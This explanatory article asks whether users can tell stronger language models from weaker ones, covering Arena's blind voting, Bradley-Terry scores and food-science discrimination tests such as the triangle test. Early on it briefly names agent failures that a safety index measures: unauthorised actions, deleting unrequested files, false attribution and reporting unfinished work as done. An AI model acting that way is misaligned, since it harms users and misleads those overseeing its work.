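# Can ordinary users tell stronger AI models from weaker ones?

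## What it means to tell two models apart

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue any text it is given. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a person types a question or an instruction (the prompt) and the model writes an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many smaller companies sell access to such models, replace them every few months, and usually present each new one as an improvement. Users' opinions of these models affect more than which subscription they buy. Public leaderboards rank models by users' votes, and developers train new models on records of which answers people liked. Both practices assume that an ordinary person who reads two answers can tell, to some useful degree, which model is better. Whether people can do this depends a good deal on what "better" means and what exactly they are asked to judge.

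### Stronger and safer

Researchers call one model stronger than another when it succeeds more often on tasks whose answers someone can check, such as a sum with one right result or a program that must pass a set of tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, publishes an aggregate measure of capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models on that index by four months on average, or 8 points. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly that far apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes performance at the frontier as converging, so a user who chooses among the leading models is often choosing between models of similar strength.

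A safer model commits fewer harmful or deceptive acts, such as deleting a file that nobody asked it to delete or reporting an unfinished job as done. Arena, the public website where visitors compare anonymous models, began publishing a safety ranking on 8 October 2026. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the new Alignment Index draws on real sessions in which models work as agents, carrying out tasks instead of only answering questions. It measures failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.

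Strength and safety are both rates over many tasks, but a user in a chat window sees only single answers to her own questions. She often asks because she does not know the answer, which makes the reply hard to check. Even a user who could check everything would learn little from one exchange. In a hypothetical case, model A answers 90% of questions correctly, model B answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent. On any one question, both are right 72% of the time and both are wrong 2% of the time, so correctness does not distinguish them in about three cases out of four. Only A is right 18% of the time and only B is right 8% of the time, so when just one model is right, it is the weaker one almost a third of the time. If the two models tend to fail on the same hard questions, such cases are rarer but favor the stronger model more reliably.

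Harmful acts should be much rarer than wrong answers, so differences in how often models commit them are even harder for users to notice. Suppose one model does something harmful in one task out of 200 and another in one out of 1,000. Over 50 tasks, nearly 80% of the worse model's users and about 95% of the better model's users would encounter no harmful act, so most users couldn't tell the models apart on this evidence. Even fewer could if some harms went unrecognised.

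### Noticing, preferring and identifying

Saying that users "can tell the difference" between models may mean any of three things: that they can notice when two answers differ, that they consistently prefer the same answer when shown the pair again, or that they can identify which answer came from the more capable model. Only the third has a right answer that depends on capability, and experimenters need an independent measure of capability to score it.

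An invented example shows how these differ. A user asks two models how many days there are from 15 January to 10 March 2028. The stronger model replies only "55 days". The weaker one presents a small table with 16 days for the rest of January, 28 for February and 10 for March, gives a total of 54 in bold, and wishes the user a pleasant trip. The correct answer is 55 because 2028 is a leap year.

A reader who only wants to know whether she has less than two months will notice at once that the two responses look different. But she may not prefer either one, since both answer her question, and she may have no idea which model is stronger.

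A reader who likes to see the working picks the table every time, and so picks the weaker model every time. A tally of his consistent choices would put the models in the wrong order. He may also prefer one answer without being able to report any difference between the two. If he sees the answers a week apart, he may give the table a higher mark each time, yet insist when asked that both answers were the same, "about eight weeks". Something must have registered for the marks to differ, but it shows only in his marking, and a direct question would miss it.

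A user can identify which model wrote an answer without comparing answers or preferring one. Suppose a careful reader sees only the answer with the table and learns that it comes from either a stronger or a weaker model. She counts on a calendar, finds the missing day and correctly says "the weaker". Her method is still unreliable, because strong models make mistakes too. With the success rates of 90% and 80% given above, and no other clue, a wrong answer is twice as likely to come from the weaker model as from the stronger one. A right answer favours the stronger model by odds of only nine to eight, which is hardly better than a guess.

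The pair also shows why identifying is much harder than the other two for an ordinary user. Anyone can see and react to layout and tone, but the evidence about capability was one day in February, which only a reader who checked would find.

### Human or machine is a separate question

Much research asks whether people can tell AI output from human work, which is a different question from whether they can tell a stronger model from a weaker one. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for Epoch AI that US adults correctly identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but only 54% for models released since 2025, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For text, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who rated news fragments on a sliding scale from certainly machine-written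 to certainly human. The ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly, and neither did the ratings of the six language models used, which ranged from small open-weight models to GPT-4o. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so the comparison with human writing rests on few human texts. The lack of a difference among the six models seems more relevant here, but the ratings measured how human the prose seemed, and two models can sound equally human while one gets far more things right. Loth and colleagues had also checked the machine texts for factual consistency so that they could measure reactions to style separately from the detection of errors, which removed evidence that might have helped readers recognise a weaker model. The image study tested whether people could spot a machine's work, so it leaves open whether they could tell which of two generators is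 more capable.

In research on images, what people liked was a poor guide to what they could identify, and that finding carries over. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* describes an informal survey in which the blog's readers judged whether fifty pictures were made by humans or AI and also chose their favourite. Huge majorities mistook several human-made digital images for AI work, yet the two best-liked pictures were by AI, as were six of the top ten. The blog suggests that readers may simply love Impressionist paintings, a style in which AI pictures happened to dominate. The finding holds even without the Impressionist pictures, when human artists took the top two places and AI kept four of the top ten. Identification was also difficult for people other than the blog's readers. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and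 colleagues, reports a success rate of 62% over some 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz.

### Blind comparison and the Arena vote

When people know which models they are comparing, the models' reputations can affect their judgment. Someone who pays for one of them has a reason to find it good, and someone who has read that a model is new will look for improvements. A blind comparison removes this influence by hiding which model is which until the judge has decided.

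Arena, which opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is the best-known blind comparison of language models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt she likes, and the site samples two models and shows their answers side by side without names. If she can't decide between them, she can keep talking to both. She then votes for one of the answers, "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the names after she votes. Chiang and colleagues chose to ask for comparisons because people don't share a common standard for marks out of ten, but anyone can say which of two answers she likes better. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes came after a single exchange.

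A visitor could easily undo the anonymity by asking a model who made it, so the researchers filter out conversations that mention names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Visitors can also choose two models by name and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues direct more votes to pairs of models that perform similarly, whose order is least certain, so voters tend to get the harder comparisons. The researchers then reweight the votes so that the uneven pairing does not distort the scores.

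Arena asks voters which answer they prefer. Its *How It Works* tells them to decide "which answer best fits your needs". Nobody asks them which model is more capable or checks whether the answer they chose is correct. Arena openly describes its leaderboards as resting on "community judgment, not static benchmarks".

Arena's voting procedure has changed over the years. Under the current instructions, in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the same two models answer follow-up questions until the visitor votes, and then a new pair replaces them. The new pair receives the winning answer from the previous round as part of the conversation, according to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* by LMArena, as the site was called for a time. Since 12 May 2026, the rankings have also included votes from people who did not come to compare models. Arena turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into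 comparisons between two randomly sampled models. These users can skip the vote, and Arena discards the skips, so every vote it keeps from this source favors one of the two answers.

Arena found two biases in these newer votes, even though the names were hidden. Voters in the converted chats favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if another model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores. Other companies have built similar tests with different designs. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one in which a user who is already chatting with one model agrees to see a rival's answer beside it, with both names hidden, and can choose "both good" where Arena has "tie".

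### From votes to scores

Votes on pairs of models must be combined to produce a ranking, which is harder when some pairs have been compared often and others hardly at all. Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight because chess players improve and decline. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that it was switching to the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical method that fits all the votes at once. This method suits language models better because a fixed version of a model does not improve with practice.

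The method gives every model a single number, its Bradley-Terry score. If D is A's score minus B's, the predicted chance that A wins a decisive vote against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A computer searches for the set of scores under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so one could add any constant to all of them. Arena multiplies its fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to make the results resemble chess ratings, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation". (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the constant e where the chess version has 10, which changes the unit of the score and leaves the shape of the curve alone.)

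When two models have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning a decisive vote. A 10-point lead raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 51.4%, a 50-point lead to 57.1%, and a 100-point lead to 64.0%. A 400-point lead gives it odds of ten to one. A 10-point lead puts one model above the other on a leaderboard, but it amounts to about 51 wins against 49 in 100 decisive votes. A user who kept her own tally would need roughly 4,600 decisive votes to distinguish that lead from chance at the usual 95% standard, and about 45 for a 100-point lead.

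The scores also predict the result for two models that users have never compared directly. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C in 64.0% of decisive votes. This prediction is reliable only to the extent that a single number can capture users' preferences for each model. If users preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which can happen when models have different strengths, no set of scores could reproduce the pattern.

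We also can't tell from a win rate which of the three abilities produced it. If model A has a 100-point lead over model B, it wins 64 votes in 100, and this could happen in several ways. Perhaps 28 voters in 100 see a clear difference and always choose A, while the other 72 choose at random. Perhaps every voter leans very slightly towards A. Or perhaps 64 voters firmly prefer A's manner and 36 firmly prefer B's, in which case all of them can tell the two apart. An even split is just as ambiguous, because voters may see no difference, or may see one clearly but disagree about which model they prefer. To find out whether people notice a difference at all, an experimenter has to ask a question that doesn't depend on taste. Food scientists do this with the triangle test, in which a person gets three samples, two of them the same, and has to pick the odd one out.

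## How sensory scientists test whether people notice a difference

The triangle test is a type of discrimination test. In these tests, people try to detect any difference between two products, and the experimenter compares their score with what guessing would produce. Rogers, Hort and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination Testing in Sensory Evaluation*, trace the approach to Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner, who studied how physical stimuli relate to sensations in the nineteenth century. According to *An Overview of Sensory Characterization Techniques*, the triangle test began in the quality control of whiskeys and beers and then spread to other drinks and foods.

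A company usually runs such a test after changing a recipe or supplier, to find out whether customers will notice. The two products have to be easy to confuse. If they obviously differ, everyone will tell them apart, and Rogers and colleagues see no point in running the test.

### The triangle test

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard procedure for the triangle test, which it revised in 2021. Under the previous edition, *Sensory analysis* (2004), the experimenter prepares both products in the same way, out of the tasters' sight, and serves them in vessels marked with three-digit codes. Each taster gets three samples, is told that two are alike, and names the one she believes is different. The tasters sit in booths and may not talk until everyone has finished. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* points out that "no difference"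 is not a permitted answer. This rule keeps the results from depending on how willing each taster is to report a difference she is unsure of. A taster who only guesses has a one in three chance of being right.

Most of the remaining rules stop people from getting the right answer without noticing a difference. Poste, Mackie and colleagues (1991), in *Laboratory methods for sensory analysis of food*, a manual from Canada's agriculture ministry, recommend random codes because people tend to associate "1" or "A" with the best sample. They also warn that when the samples don't really differ, tasters generally pick the middle one. If the odd sample were always in the middle, a whole panel could score well without detecting it. Experimenters therefore use all six orders (AAB, ABA, BAA, ABB, BAB and BBA) equally often, so that the odd sample is in the middle for only a third of the tasters. In *Practical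 example of the application of the simple triangular test*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, twelve tasters need 18 samples of the old formula and 18 of the new, enough for two sets in each order.

The samples should also differ only in the property being tested. If a new sweetener makes a drink slightly paler, tasters may pick out the odd glass by its colour. ISO suggests using light filters or dim lighting to hide irrelevant colour differences. Poste and colleagues had reservations about coloured lights because differences in the depth of colour still showed and some of their panelists felt claustrophobic on entering the room.

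ISO limits the triangle test to fairly homogeneous products. If two spoonfuls from the same pot of stew taste different, a perceptive taster may name one of them as the odd sample, and the experimenter will mark her wrong. For products that vary like this, researchers developed the degree-of-difference test, in which people rate how different two samples are. Even with a uniform product, a successful triangle test shows only that people perceived some difference, not its size, its direction or the attribute responsible.

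### Other ways to put the question

In a duo-trio test the taster also receives three samples, but one is labelled R, for reference. One of the other two is identical to R, and the taster has to say which one differs. A guess is right half the time. ISO's standard for this method, *Sensory analysis* (2017), describes it as easier for tasters than the triangle test but statistically less efficient. Poste and colleagues recommend it for strong flavours because a taster need not compare the two non-reference samples with each other.

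Audio engineers often use the ABX test instead. The listener hears two known samples, such as an original recording (A) and a compressed version (B), and then an unknown sample, X, which is a copy of one of them. The listener must say whether X is A or B, so a guess is again right half the time. Because A and B are both available during the test, the listener doesn't have to rely on an old memory of either.

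The same-different test gives the results that are hardest to interpret, although it looks like the most natural design. A person receives two samples, which may come from one product (a matched pair) or two (an unmatched pair), and says whether they are the same or different. If half the pairs are matched, someone who guesses will be right about half the time, and so will someone who always says "different". People also differ in how large a difference they want to feel before they report one, a problem called response bias. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, compare this to a sensory yardstick whose length varies between people, and in one person over time. A taster with sharp senses and a long yardstick may say "same" about two products that she registers as different.

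Tasters' raw answers can be misleading. In an example from *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2024), tasters say "same" for 27 of 100 pairs of identical samples and 21 of 100 pairs of different samples, so they call 73 of the identical pairs different. An experimenter who served only the pairs of different samples would see 79 "different" answers in 100 and might conclude that nearly everyone noticed the change. The evidence that tasters can tell the samples apart is only the small difference between 79 and 73.

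The two-alternative forced choice, or 2-AFC, avoids this problem by telling the taster which quality to judge. The taster receives one sample of each product and answers a question such as "Which is sweeter?" A guess is right half the time. The three-sample version, 3-AFC, uses the same three glasses as a triangle test, but the taster picks the sweetest (or the least sweet, if the odd glass is the weaker one). A guess is then right a third of the time. Both designs require the experimenter to know in advance how the products differ. If a new sweetener leaves the sweetness unchanged but adds a bitter aftertaste, a 2-AFC on sweetness could miss a change that many people notice.

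### A triangle test with sixty people

Suppose a lemonade maker adds slightly more sugar to the recipe and gives 60 people one triangle test each, with ten people for each serving order. If nobody can taste the change, each person has a one-in-three chance of success, and the maker should expect about 20 correct answers. The actual number will vary by luck. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k correct answers in 60 guesses:

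P(k) = C(60, k) × (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(60−k)

where C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. To find the chance of 26 or more correct answers, one adds up the probabilities from k = 26 to k = 60, which gives 6.8%. For 27 or more, the sum is 4.0%. By the usual convention a result counts as significant if guessing would produce one at least as good no more than 5% of the time. The lemonade maker therefore needs 27 correct answers. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, calls this number the critical value: the smallest score that guessing reaches or exceeds with a probability of at most 5%.

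The share of correct answers needed for a significant result falls as the panel grows, from 45% with 60 tasters to under 37% (about 220 correct answers) with 600. A large panel can therefore make a tiny difference statistically significant. In a worked example from Poste and colleagues, 21 of 36 people picked out the odd sample of canned tomatoes, which would have a probability of 0.002 if everyone were guessing. They caution that a higher level of significance is stronger evidence that a difference exists, not evidence that the difference is larger.

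### From a score to a share of people

To say how large a difference is, experimenters long relied on a simple account known as the guessing model. It divides people into discriminators, who detect the difference every time, and everyone else, who always guesses. If q is the proportion of discriminators, then in a triangle test the share p of correct answers should be

p = 1/3 + (2/3)q

The discriminators, a share q of the participants, all answer correctly. The rest guess, and a third of them are right by luck. The total share of correct answers is therefore p = q + (1 − q)/3, which gives q = (3p − 1)/2.

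If 27 of the 60 lemonade drinkers are right, p is 0.45 and q is 0.175. So 10 or 11 people would have tasted the extra sugar, and 16 or 17 of the other 49 or 50 would have guessed correctly. This estimate is very rough, because at the usual 95% standard the same result is compatible with any proportion of people tasting the sugar from zero to somewhat over a third.

For tests with a one-in-two chance, such as duo-trio and 2-AFC, the corresponding formula is p = 1/2 + q/2. Businesses like the proportion of discriminators because it seems to directly measure how many customers will notice a difference. But it assumes that people come in these two types, and a person who tastes the difference once may well miss it the next time. Christensen, who refers to work by Daniel Ennis, considers the assumption almost always unreasonable.

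### Thurstone's model

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a different account, in which everyone perceives the difference, but unreliably. The same lemonade tastes sweeter on some sips than on others. Wichchukit and O'Mahony list several causes. Saliva dilutes the drink by varying amounts, the tongue adapts to repeated tasting, nerves fire spontaneously, and the taster has to compare each sip with an imperfect memory of the last one. The product itself may also vary slightly.

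In Thurstone's model, these impressions are draws from a bell curve, with a separate curve for each lemonade. The new lemonade's curve has the same width as the old one's but is centred a little higher. The distance between the two centres, divided by the standard deviation of either curve (a measure of its width), is called d-prime (d'). The curves coincide when d' is 0, so nobody can distinguish the drinks, and they barely overlap when d' is 3. Radar engineers needed much the same quantity, a signal-to-noise ratio, to describe how well an operator could tell an aircraft's echo from background noise.

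The model makes an exact prediction for 2-AFC. The taster compares two impressions and names the stronger one, so she is right whenever the new lemonade happens to taste sweeter than the old. On average the new one is ahead by d'. But both impressions vary, and the difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, where a single draw has 1. The chance that the difference comes out positive is therefore

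p = Φ(d'/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. If d' is 1, p is Φ(0.707), or 76%. Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest using these percentages to get a feel for d'. Since 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection, they treat a d' of 1 as roughly the threshold of perception. A d' of 2 gives 92% correct and a d' of 3 gives 98%.

A triangle test needs a different calculation because the taster follows a different rule. She looks for the two samples that seem most alike and names the third, since nobody has told her to attend to sweetness. She is right only if the two identical samples seem more alike to her than either does to the third. Christensen gives the formula as an integral that has to be solved numerically. For a d' of 1, it gives about 42% correct answers, only nine percentage points better than guessing.

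### The paradox of the discriminating non-discriminators

So the same lemonade and the same people can produce 42% correct answers in a triangle test and 76% in a 2-AFC. Some of this gap comes from the tests' different chance levels, which the guessing model corrects for. But even after the correction, the triangle result implies that about 13% of people are discriminators, while the 2-AFC result implies 52%. The two figures can't both be right, because the proportion of people who can taste the extra sugar shouldn't depend on how many glasses they receive.

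Some people who fail to find the odd sample in a triangle test can still pick out the stronger sample more often than chance would predict, even though the guessing model classes them as non-discriminators. Food scientists observed this long before they could explain it. Byer and Abrams compared triangle tests with two-sample tests in 1953, and Gridgeman took up the puzzle in 1970.

The Dutch researcher Jan Frijters gave the solution in a paper called "The Paradox of Discriminatory Nondiscriminators Resolved". According to his *Obituary*, he explained the gap between the triangle test and the 3-AFC by the different tasks tasters are given. The two tests make a clean comparison because only the question has to change. The taster can receive the same three glasses in both and has the same one-in-three chance of guessing right.

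A taster can fail to pick the odd glass out of three but succeed in picking the sweetest, even if her perceptions are the same in both tasks. In an invented example, the old lemonade averages 5 on a scale of sweetness and the new one averages 6. Single impressions vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so d' is 1. The taster receives two glasses of the old lemonade, which strike her as 3.9 and 5.2, and one of the new, which strikes her as 5.8. If she is looking for the odd one out, she names the glass at 3.9 because the other two seem closer to each other, and she is wrong because that glass is one of the two identical ones. If she is looking for the sweetest, she correctly names the glass at 5.8.

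Such accidents are common when d' is 1. Two sips of the same lemonade then differ by about 1.13 on average, which is more than the distance between the averages of the two recipes. These chance differences often mislead a taster looking for the closest pair, while a taster looking for the sweetest glass can ignore how the other two compare. In Thurstone's model, everyone has the same modest sensitivity to the sugar and the question determines how much use they can make of it, so there is no need to divide people into those who can taste the sugar and those who can't.

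Bi and Kuesten use scores from hypothetical panels of 100 to show that the methods agree. A d' of about 1 corresponds to 76 correct answers in a 2-AFC test, 64 in a 3-AFC, 58 in a duo-trio and 42 in a triangle test. The same-different example with 27 and 21 "same" answers also gives a d' of about 1. Experimenters can therefore use d' to compare results from different designs, which they can't safely do with raw percentages or proportions of discriminators.

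*Replacing Corn and Wheat in Layer Diets with Hulless Oats Shows Effects* reports triangle tests on eggs from hens fed different grains. About half the tasters correctly told the eggs of oat-fed hens from the others. Under the guessing model, that means roughly a quarter of them noticed the difference. The researchers estimated d' at 1.41 when the oats came with corn and 1.52 when they came with wheat. If they could name the quality in which the eggs differed, a d' of that size would mean about 85% correct answers in a 2-AFC. Among tasters who answered correctly, only 55% said they were sure when the oats came with corn, and 48% when they came with wheat.

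Thurstone's model simplifies by assuming that the impressions follow bell curves of equal width and that tasters use the rule the experimenter has in mind. A person in a triangle test who suspects that the glasses differ in sugar may instead look for the sweetest one, which will make d' look larger than it is. The basic version also treats everyone as equally sensitive, although people vary. Christensen describes statistical models in which the chance of noticing differs from person to person, which seems more realistic than giving everyone the same chance or dividing people sharply into two types. To fit such a model, the experimenter has to test the same people several times, because a single answer can't show whether someone is sensitive or lucky.

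### How many judgments a test needs

A panel can easily miss a difference that exists. A test's power is the probability that it will give a significant result when there is a difference of a stated size, and experimenters often aim for 80%. If d' is 1, about 25 people in a 60-person triangle test should answer correctly, but 27 are required for a significant result. The test's power is therefore only a little more than a third.

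Christensen gives a formula for the number of judgments needed, based on the normal approximation to the binomial. With the 5% standard and 80% power it becomes

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is the chance level and p₁ the expected share of correct answers. For a triangle test with a d' of 1, p₀ is 0.333 and p₁ is 0.418, and n is about 200. For a 2-AFC, p₀ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.760, and n is about 20. The denominator accounts for nearly all of this tenfold gap. The expected score is 8.5 percentage points above chance in the triangle test and 26 points above it in the 2-AFC, and the required number grows with the inverse square of that margin.

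These figures are approximate because judgments are counted in whole numbers. An exact calculation for the 2-AFC shows that 18 judgments give a power of 75%, but 20 give only 66%, because the critical value rises from 13 to 15. The smallest panel size to exceed 80% is 23. Christensen found that power can also fall as the panel grows in triangle tests for a d' of 0.9. In that case 297 judgments are enough for 80% power but 300 are not, and the power stays above 80% only from 318 onwards.

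| Test | Correct by guessing | Correct if d' = 1 | Discriminators according to the guessing model | Judgments needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 13% | about 200 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58% | 16% | about 225 |
| 3-AFC | 33% | 63% | 45% | 16 |
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76% | 52% | 23 |

Experimenters still use the triangle test despite these results because they often don't know what has changed for the taster. A different flour may affect a biscuit's colour, crunch and sweetness at once, and a question about any one of them could miss the rest. People who buy biscuits also aren't told what to look for, so the poor triangle score may reflect what they notice at home better than the good 2-AFC score does.

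### When a test finds nothing

Suppose that only 22 of the 60 lemonade drinkers find the odd glass. This result isn't significant, but it doesn't show that customers can't tell the new recipe from the old. A test with 60 people would usually miss a d' of 1, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that d' is below 1. With an even smaller panel, the maker could make almost any change look undetectable.

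ISO defines the alpha-risk as the risk of concluding that there is a perceptible difference when there is none, and the beta-risk as the risk of concluding that there is no perceptible difference when there is one. An ordinary difference test limits the alpha-risk to 5% but sets no limit on the beta-risk, which depends on the panel. A manufacturer who hopes that nobody will notice a cheaper ingredient has more reason to limit the beta-risk because, as Poste and colleagues point out, customers who notice may stop buying the product.

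To show that two products are alike, the experimenter must run a similarity test. She first decides how large a difference would still be acceptable, then assumes that the real difference is at least that large. She rejects this assumption only if the panel gives so few correct answers that a difference of that size would rarely produce such a low score. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that the products are alike, so a small panel no longer helps the manufacturer, because it can rule out only large differences.

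In an example from Christensen, an experimenter runs 100 duo-trio tests to show that fewer than a third of people can tell two products apart. If exactly a third could, she would expect about 67 correct answers and would see 58 or fewer only 4% of the time, so she can declare the products similar only if the score is 58 or lower. She has a 96% chance of doing so if there is no difference, but only a 38% chance if a fifth of people can tell the products apart, even though a fifth is well below her limit. Showing similarity reliably therefore takes a much larger panel when there is a small difference than when there is none.

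A difference test and a similarity test on the same data can both be significant, or neither can. *sensR part2*, a teaching script from the Technical University of Denmark, includes a triangle test with 40 correct answers out of 100. That is too few to establish a difference and too many to establish that fewer than 20% of people are discriminators, so the experimenter has learned little. In another example, the percentage is the same but the sample is larger, with 80 correct out of 200. The difference is now significant, and so is the finding that fewer than 25% of people are discriminators. These two findings are compatible because some people can notice the change while the share who do is below the limit.

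The choice of limit matters more than any of the calculations, and statistics can't determine it. A limit of 20% discriminators is looser than it sounds. In a triangle test, it corresponds to a d' of 1.29, and if the same people had to say which lemonade was sweeter, about 82% would be right. The experimenter can avoid such surprises by setting the limit in units of d', but the limit still has to be sensible. Bi and Kuesten illustrate their method with an estimated d' of 2.49 and a limit of 3. The products pass as similar, although tasters in a 2-AFC would distinguish them correctly about 96% of the time. The example only demonstrates the arithmetic, but a company could publish such a result and truthfully report a significant finding of similarity.

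Differences between people also cause more trouble in similarity tests than in difference tests. If no one can taste a difference, everyone has the same chance of guessing right, so the usual calculation for a difference test holds. A similarity test assumes that a difference exists, and some people may be much better at detecting it than others. Christensen warns that testers using the standard calculation may then conclude too readily that the products are similar. The calculation also applies to the population average, so a product could pass even if a small group of sensitive customers notices the change every time.

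### Why the panels are separate

Poste and colleagues distinguish affective tests, which measure whether people like a product, from discriminative tests, which measure whether they notice a difference. The two can look almost identical. In a 2-AFC, which is a discriminative test, a person receives two glasses of lemonade and says which is sweeter. In a preference test, she says which she likes better. Only the first question has a right answer, and this affects the scoring. In the 2-AFC, the experimenter knows which lemonade contains more sugar, so only a high number of correct answers counts as evidence, and 37 out of 60 are enough. In the preference test, either lemonade could win, so the experimenter has to allow for a surprising result in both directions, and one lemonade needs 39 of the 60 votes.

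Sensory scientists traditionally use selected and trained assessors for analytical work, and ask regular consumers of the product what they like. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, call this division one of the central dogmas of the field. Training a panel can take weeks or months. Poste and colleagues recommend screening two or three times as many people as needed and choosing a new panel for each product, because someone who is good at telling cheeses apart may be bad at telling wines apart. They also train panelists to disregard their personal preferences.

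This training makes the panelists unsuitable as a sample of customers. Someone who has spent weeks learning to isolate a faint bitterness no longer drinks lemonade as other people do, and a dozen people would be too few to represent the buying public anyway. But consumers judge a product as a whole, as Ares and Varela explain, and their general impression may colour their answer to a question about one attribute. Poste and colleagues call this a halo effect. Even panelists show it, often rating dry meat as tougher when they assess several qualities together than when they assess tenderness alone.

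Researchers disagree about whether sensory analysis should be left to trained tasters. According to Ares and Varela, consumers were long regarded as incapable of analytical tasks, but new methods for describing products have reopened the debate in the last couple of decades. A triangle test requires no special vocabulary, and Rogers and colleagues accept that untrained consumers sometimes take part. The choice of panel depends on what the experimenter wants to claim. If trained tasters detect a difference in a well-powered test, the products differ perceptibly, but ordinary buyers may still not notice. If the products pass a strict similarity test with trained tasters, buyers are unlikely to notice a difference either.

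There are stronger reasons to test separately whether people notice a difference and which option they prefer than to use different people for the two tests. If people split evenly between two lemonades, the result can't show whether they noticed no difference or noticed one and disagreed about which was better. The same is true of an even split in Arena votes. A triangle test with the same people could settle this, unlike a larger preference test. Sensory scientists would class an Arena vote as an affective test on untrained consumers.

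## Running such a test on language models

Unlike two glasses of lemonade poured from one jug, two answers from one chatbot to the same prompt usually differ. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word) and usually draws one at random, so the answers soon diverge. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from five chatbots using ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 1. Two answers from one model to the same prompt averaged 0.66, and answers from two different models averaged 0.50.

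Some models give more varied answers to the same prompt than others. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues gave 12 models about 5,000 prompts and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each model. Answers from Microsoft's WizardLM-2-8x22B were the most similar to one another, and GPT-4's were the least similar.

### Why a copied answer won't do

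An experimenter could show one answer twice beside an answer from the other model. Nearly all readers would find the odd text by matching the opening words. They would find it just as easily if it were another answer from the same model, so the experimenter would learn nothing about the models. She could also set each model to always choose the most probable word, which removes most of the randomness. But readers could still match the copies, and most users never see a model in that setting.

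Alternatively, she could collect three separate answers, two from model A and one from model B, and ask which one came from a different model. If the models were interchangeable, a guess would be right a third of the time, as in an ordinary triangle test. But the test becomes unreliable if she shows the same three answers to the whole panel. Suppose one answer is twice as long as the others and nearly all of 60 readers choose it. If that answer came from B, the panel gets a near-perfect score. Even with interchangeable models, there is a one-in-three chance that the long answer came from B, whereas a sound test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

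In the European Sensory Network's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, Fiorella Sinesio warns that triangle tests on foods made from variable ingredients often give false significant results. Tests of chatbots can have the same problem if one answer happens to be long. Adding readers wouldn't help, because they would all see that same answer. The experimenter needs many prompts and new answers for each.

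### Same-model pairs as controls

Food scientists handle variable products by measuring how much they vary. In the degree-of-difference test, which Aust and colleagues introduced in 1985, people rated pairs of samples from the unchanged product as well as pairs that included the new one. Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006), in *Degree of difference testing*, found that this design could miss a real change, depending on which batch of the old product was the reference, so they compared the new product with each of several old batches.

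Sinesio describes an extension with two batches of each product, which suits chatbots well. The experimenter gets two answers from each model to the same prompt, A1 and A2 from one and B1 and B2 from the other. Of the six possible pairs, two come from the same model (A1–A2 and B1–B2) and four are mixed. Readers rate how different the two answers in each pair are, without knowing where they came from. If the mixed pairs get clearly higher ratings on average, readers perceive a difference between the models beyond each model's own variation.

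The test needs control pairs from both models. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 5, pairs from A average 2.0, pairs from B average 3.0 and mixed pairs average 2.6. An experimenter who used controls only from A would see a gap of 0.6 and conclude that readers noticed a change of model. Controls from both models average 2.5, which reduces the gap to 0.1. Most of the first gap arose because B's answers vary more than A's.

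She can't compare the ratings with zero either, because two answers from one model will usually seem somewhat different, as two sips of the same lemonade do. Bi and Kuesten (2025) point out in *Thurstonian Model for the Difference-from-Control Test* that such ratings are never negative, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

The same pairs would also work in a same-different test, where the same-model pairs would show the readers' response bias. BSI, the British standards body, lists the "A – not A" test as an option when identical samples are hard to obtain. In that test, readers would study several answers from model A, then decide whether A wrote each new answer.

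### What a 65% win rate can mean

Controls help to show whether people notice a difference, but preference votes alone can't separate how often one model gives the better answer from how reliably voters recognise it. Suppose model A wins 65% of decisive votes against model B. A could have given the better answer to 65% of the prompts, with voters recognising the better answer every time, or it could have been better on every prompt, with voters choosing its answer only 65% of the time.

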